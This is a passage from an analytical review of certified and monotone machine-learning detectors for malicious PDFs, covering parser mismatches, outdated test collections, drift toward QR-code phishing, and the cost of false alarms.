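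The second row shows that constraining only the last layer is not enough. The zeros in the last column follow from the proofs, so the F1 scores are more informative. MalSets scored 14.5 points higher than the monotone trees and slightly higher than the ordinary network. But its score was a fifth lower than without the monotone head, and the best earlier detector without a guarantee reached 43.6%. An F1 score of 38.4% is also low in absolute terms. For example, a detector would have that score if it caught 38.4% of malware and about six in ten of its alarms were false.

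Most of the advantage over earlier monotone networks seems to come from taking the maximum. A version with a fixed list of 10,000 features scored 36.9%, and one with 100,000 scored 40.5%, higher than MalSets itself. If a benign app contains all of a malicious app's features that the detector uses, a monotone detector must give the benign app at least as high a score. More features help because they make this overlap less likely. With 10,000 features, Herzog and colleagues appear to have found it for 32% of malware, compared with 14% with 100,000 features and 3% with no fixed list.

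Regular retraining narrows the gap between detectors with and without a guarantee. When altered malware entered the monthly updates, the version without the monotone head missed 24.5% of the malware it would otherwise have detected, instead of 96.5%. Its F1 score was 36.7%, 1.7 points below MalSets's. When the attacker kept adding code until the detector was too confident to select the app for labelling, its F1 score fell to 30.3%, while MalSets's did not change.

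Herzog and colleagues did not test MalSets on PDFs, though they list structural paths among the features that would suit it. Their threat model excludes removals, but they note that attackers delete content from PDFs, so an evaluation on PDFs would have to include such changes. Monotonicity also doesn't stop an attacker from adding malicious features to benign training files, which might teach the detector to treat those features as harmless.

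## Do the guarantees hold for real files in real use?

The proofs for certified and monotone detectors are about feature vectors, so they protect someone opening a file only if the detector's parser finds the same objects in it as the program that opens it. Certified accuracy is also an average over test files, so if those files are old, it is little evidence of how well the detector handles today's malware. Organisations will also stop using a detector that blocks too many legitimate documents.

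### When the parser and the reader disagree

If a file *z* has a certified radius of *r*, its certificate covers every altered file *z′* for which

l0(φ(*z*), φ(*z′*)) ≤ *r*

The mapping φ includes the detector's parser, so this distance depends on the objects that the parser finds, while the harm depends on the objects that the reader program finds. Suppose a malicious file has 100 structural paths and a certified radius of 13, and an attacker adds two more paths. If the parser stops partway through the edited file and finds only 50 of the original paths, the distance is 50 instead of 2, so the certificate does not apply. Monotone detectors have the same problem, because the parser has turned an addition to the file into a removal from the vector.

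To measure how often tools misread PDFs, Carmony, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Extract Me If You Can*, used Adobe Reader itself as the reference. They modified two versions of the program to record every script that ran when a file opened. They then compared these records with the output of four tools on 163,306 PDFs obtained from VirusTotal in February 2015. The newer version of Reader ran scripts from 1,443 malicious and 3,261 benign files. The table shows in how many of these files each tool found no script at all:

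| Tool | Malicious files missed | Benign files missed |
|---|---|---|
| libpdfjs | 429 | 6 |
| jsunpack-n | 11 | 140 |
| Origami | 434 | 80 |
| PDFiD | 423 | 377 |

On average, the tools missed 22% of the malicious files, but one tool, jsunpack-n, missed only 11 and extracted the wrong script from 16 more. Liu and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they cite the study as showing that every parser failed on hundreds of malware samples.

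The disagreement arises partly because the PDF standard is vague in places and partly because Adobe Reader departs from it so that more documents will open. Many of the missed malicious files seemed designed to confuse parsers. Even the two versions of Reader interpreted two malicious files differently. Endignoux and Levillain (2017), who built a toolkit for dissecting PDFs, also describe the format's low-level structure as a known source of confusion for reader programs. The problem persists. The technology news site IT-Online reports that the security company Check Point has warned of files that open normally for the user but defeat automated tools.

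These figures do not show how often a structural detector would fail, because a parser can record the path to a script without recovering the script's text. This applies even though libpdfjs uses Poppler, the same library as the 2013 structural detector. A better parser can still improve detection. In the same study, PJScan, the 2011 detector that analyses scripts, caught 68% of the malicious files with its own parser and 96% when the older version of Reader replaced it. Its false positive rate rose from 0.18% to 0.32%. The comparison slightly favours Reader because it left out files that this version could not open.

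Using the real reader takes 3.93 seconds per file, compared with 0.05 for libpdfjs. This method reproduces the behaviour of only one version of one program, so Carmony and colleagues recommend it for organisations where everyone uses the same version. The alternative is to improve an independent parser, but they point out that nobody can guarantee it will follow Reader's logic exactly.

Liu and colleagues took this second route in 2025 with PDFObj IR's parser, which repairs malformed files. It finished every file in their two collections, but they counted a failure only when a parser stopped early, and did not check whether it found the same objects as a PDF reader. For example, when a reference leads nowhere, the parser adds an empty object, which a PDF reader may not do. When the cross-reference table is broken, the parser scans the whole body and may find objects that no PDF reader would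 load. Such objects could add paths that lower an ordinary network's score, though not a monotone detector's.

Chen and colleagues used a version of the parser pdfrw adapted to malformed malware, and it still failed on 32 of their 3,448 malicious test files. Counting those 32 as uncertified would slightly lower the single-subtree model's certified accuracy for insertions, from 91.86% to 91.0%. But the standard version of pdfrw stopped early on 4,640 of the roughly 65,000 files in the 2025 test, or about 7%. A detector needs a rule for such files, and no certificate covers that rule. Letting them through could admit malware, while blocking them could add thousands of false alarms.

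### Old test files

Most of the robust PDF detectors were trained and tested on the Contagio collection, which dates from 2013. Alani and Damiani report that an earlier team found two faults in it: 44% of the entries were duplicates, and 74% of the malicious samples relied only on JavaScript and opening actions.

Duplicate files affect certified accuracy as well as ordinary accuracy. Files with the same feature vector receive the same result, so one successful proof can count many times. If many of Chen and colleagues' 3,416 test files are duplicates, their certified accuracies are based on far fewer independent cases.

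Later collections also have faults. PdfRep, from 2023, is the largest, with 493,238 files, but Alani and Damiani note that many of them come from Contagio and other old sources. Its published data also reduce each file to 15 features, so a detector based on structural paths can't use them. Alani and Damiani's 2026 collection has newer malware, but Jaiswal and Granmo found that four fifths of its malicious samples were duplicates, a larger share than the one reported for Contagio.

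The 2020 tests also used old software. Chen and colleagues checked whether altered files still did harm by opening them in Adobe Reader 8.1.1 on Windows XP, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2014. This was a reasonable choice, since old attacks often fail on newer readers, but it means the tests cannot show which of the attacks would still work on a current computer. The certified accuracies are unaffected because they are calculated from feature vectors, without opening files in a reader.

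### Robust detectors on newer files

Liu and colleagues ran two earlier robust detectors on an extended dataset of about 21,000 malicious and 24,000 benign files, all newer than the Contagio files. One was the 2019 classifier that Tong and colleagues retrained with conserved features. The other was Chen and colleagues' unlimited-insertion model from 2020. Both were the original trained models, with no retraining on newer files. All figures are percentages:

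| Detector | Malware caught, Contagio | False positive rate, Contagio | Malware caught, extended | False positive rate, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conserved features (2019) | 99.75 | 4.96 | 97.31 | 12.59 |
| Unlimited-insertion model (2020) | 99.97 | 1.89 | 97.04 | 25.28 |
| PDFObj IR, language model trained on Contagio only | 99.97 | 0.11 | 97.82 | 8.60 |
| PDFObj IR, language model trained on both collections | 99.94 | 0.07 | 98.14 | 4.77 |

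The 2020 model's accuracy fell from 99.15% to 85.15%, and the 2019 model's from 97.58% to 92.04%. Neither model missed much more malware than before. Most of the loss came from flagging benign files as malicious, which the 2020 model did to a quarter of them. The third row is the fairest comparison with PDFObj IR, because the language model in the last row had processed the extended files during training.

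Liu and colleagues attribute the false alarms to drift, the gradual change in the files a detector has to classify. They argue that benign PDFs are changing faster than malicious ones. Verified training may make a detector more sensitive to this change, because it teaches the network to give little weight to benign content. The experiment cannot confirm this explanation, because it did not include an ordinary network trained on the same structural paths.

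The benign files may also have been harder than those in everyday mail. They included bills, books and interactive forms, and some came from the PDF Association's "stressful" corpus. The 25% rate therefore does not predict the rate in a typical office, but it is more than 13 times the rate on the Contagio files. The model that produced it was the only one of Chen and colleagues' verified models in the comparison, so it is unknown how the single-subtree model, which had a lower rate of 0.56%, would do on these files.

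The study gives no certified accuracy for the extended files. For the 2020 model, it could be at most 97.04%, because a file that the detector misses cannot be certified as malicious. The true figure could be much lower, since the detector may classify a new file correctly but by too small a margin to certify it.

Developers usually deal with drift by retraining on recent files, and Chen and colleagues' training took only 84 minutes. However, a certificate applies only to the network weights it was proved for, so developers would have to rerun the proofs after every update and might find that some old malware was no longer certified.

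### What malicious PDFs do now

Drift also affects malicious files, many of which now contain no exploit. In Microsoft's own figures for April to June 2026 (*Email threat landscape*, 2026), attempts to steal passwords made up 94–96% of the attacks that used a malicious file, and traditional malware only 4–6%. PDFs accounted for 24–31% of the malicious files, second only to HTML attachments.

Many of these PDFs show a QR code, a square barcode that a phone turns into a web link. *The rising threat of email attachments* (2025), by the security company Barracuda, reports QR codes in 68% of malicious PDF attachments. Barracuda's figure for January 2026 was 70%, from an analysis of 3.1 billion emails summarised in Digitalisation World's *Barracuda Networks highlights rising email threats in 2026 report*. Some malicious PDFs don't need a link. Barracuda estimated that 12% were sextortion scams,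 which threaten to expose sexual material unless the victim pays in Bitcoin, according to International Security Journal's *Barracuda releases its Email Threats Report for 2025*.

Check Point gives a similar account, according to IT-Online. PDFs make up 22% of the malicious email attachments in its data. Exploits have become less reliable because reader programs update often and browsers now open PDFs by default, and security products catch many JavaScript attacks. Criminals have turned instead to links, QR codes and phone numbers they persuade victims to call. Alani and Damiani cite a 2025 list from another security company, Kaspersky, which includes forms that ask for private information and still images that look like videos with a play button.

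All these companies sell protection against the threats they count. Their percentages are not comparable because they count different things, but they agree that deception has largely replaced exploits in mass email.

The mix can also change within months. Microsoft detected 18.7 million QR-code attacks in March 2026 but only 8.3 million in June. PDFs carried 79% of these attacks in April and 58% in June, as more arrived in Word documents. In March, Microsoft had disrupted Tycoon2FA, a service that rents out phishing tools, and phishing linked to it fell to 8% of its earlier volume. But Tycoon2FA accounted for only a fifth of QR-code campaigns in March, so the decline must have had other causes too.

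A structural detector treats a QR code like any other image. Suppose two invoices have identical structures, but one shows a company logo and the other a QR code that leads to a fake sign-in page. Their l0 distance is 0, so the detector must give both the same verdict and will either block the legitimate invoice or miss the fraud. A certificate can show that the verdict is stable, but it can't make the verdict correct for both files. Catching this fraud requires evidence from outside the structure, such as the address in the code or the sender of the email.

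Exploits have not disappeared, however. Alani and Damiani point to a serious flaw discovered in 2025 in Google Chrome's PDF viewer, and they found that `/JavaScript` markers were still the most informative feature in their collection. They conclude that a malicious PDF is now usually a "dropper", which brings in other malware and seldom carries the final attack.

The email figures differ from this partly because Microsoft counts attacks, so one phishing campaign can add millions, while a collection such as VirusTotal's consists of separate files. Microsoft's 4–6% for malware also covers every file type, so the share among PDFs could be higher or lower. Neither source measures harm. A single targeted exploit might do more damage than thousands of phishing emails, so protection against exploits can be valuable even if they are rare.

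### False alarms in 100,000 files a day

Suppose an organisation receives 100,000 PDFs a day, of which 100 are malicious. That is a plausible share, since Smutz and Stavrou found 297 malicious files among 100,000, mostly from a university network. The expected number of false alarms is the false positive rate multiplied by the 99,900 benign files. The table applies this to three of Chen and colleagues' models. The last column assumes that each model catches all 100 malicious files:

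| Model | False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | about 70 | 59% |
| Single-subtree model | 0.56% | about 560 | 15% |
| Unlimited-insertion model | 1.89% | about 1,890 | 5% |

If an analyst needs five minutes to clear each false alarm, the ordinary network creates about six hours of work a day, the single-subtree model 47 hours, and the unlimited-insertion model 158 hours, enough to occupy about 20 people full time. Chen and colleagues call the single-subtree model's increase to 0.56% acceptable, but in this example it means eight times as many false alarms as the ordinary network produces.

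The rates are uncertain because the test included only 2,698 benign files. The ordinary network's false positive rate of 0.07% comes from two misclassified files, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 0.27%, or roughly 10 to 270 false alarms a day. The range is about 310 to 920 for the single-subtree model and about 1,400 to 2,500 for the unlimited-insertion model. These ranges account only for chance in the choice of test files, not for drift. At the 25.28% false positive rate measured on the extended dataset, the unlimited-insertion model would raise more than 25,000 false alarms a day, about 250 for every malicious file.

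The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common malware is. Alani and Damiani cite a 2019 study that judged about 2% of roughly two million PDFs from CiteSeerX, a search engine for scientific papers, to be malicious. At that rate, 2,000 of the 100,000 files would be malicious. The single-subtree model would still raise about 550 false alarms, but 78% of its alarms would be real. A certified detector may therefore be more practical for files that something else has already marked as suspicious than for all incoming mail.

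Raising the detector's threshold would also reduce false alarms, but some malicious files would lose their certificates. Another option is to check each alarm with a slower method. Alani and Damiani suggest running a fast static classifier first, then analysing how the suspicious files behave. At the speed of Carmony and colleagues' modified Reader, one machine would need about 4.5 days to open all 100,000 files, but a little over two hours to open the 1,990 that the unlimited-insertion model flags.

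This would make the false alarms manageable, but it would weaken the guarantee. If the system blocks a file only when both stages flag it, the certificate proves only that the file will reach the second stage, and an attacker can evade the system by fooling that stage alone. The modified Reader records only scripts that run automatically, so it would also clear most of the phishing PDFs described above. Blocking a file when either stage flags it would preserve the guarantee but keep every false alarm.

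### Evidence of deployment

None of the studies discussed here reports a certified PDF detector in everyday use. Chen and colleagues released their code but tested their models only in the laboratory. A security company could be using such a detector without announcing it, but there are no published figures for false alarms, missed attacks or parser failures from a certified PDF detector on live traffic.

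The closest known example is Microsoft's Defender antivirus service, which has used monotone models since 2018. This shows that a detector with a guarantee against added features can work on a large scale, at least alongside ordinary models. The published results cover malware in general and give no separate figures for PDFs, so they are not evidence for certified PDF detectors in particular.
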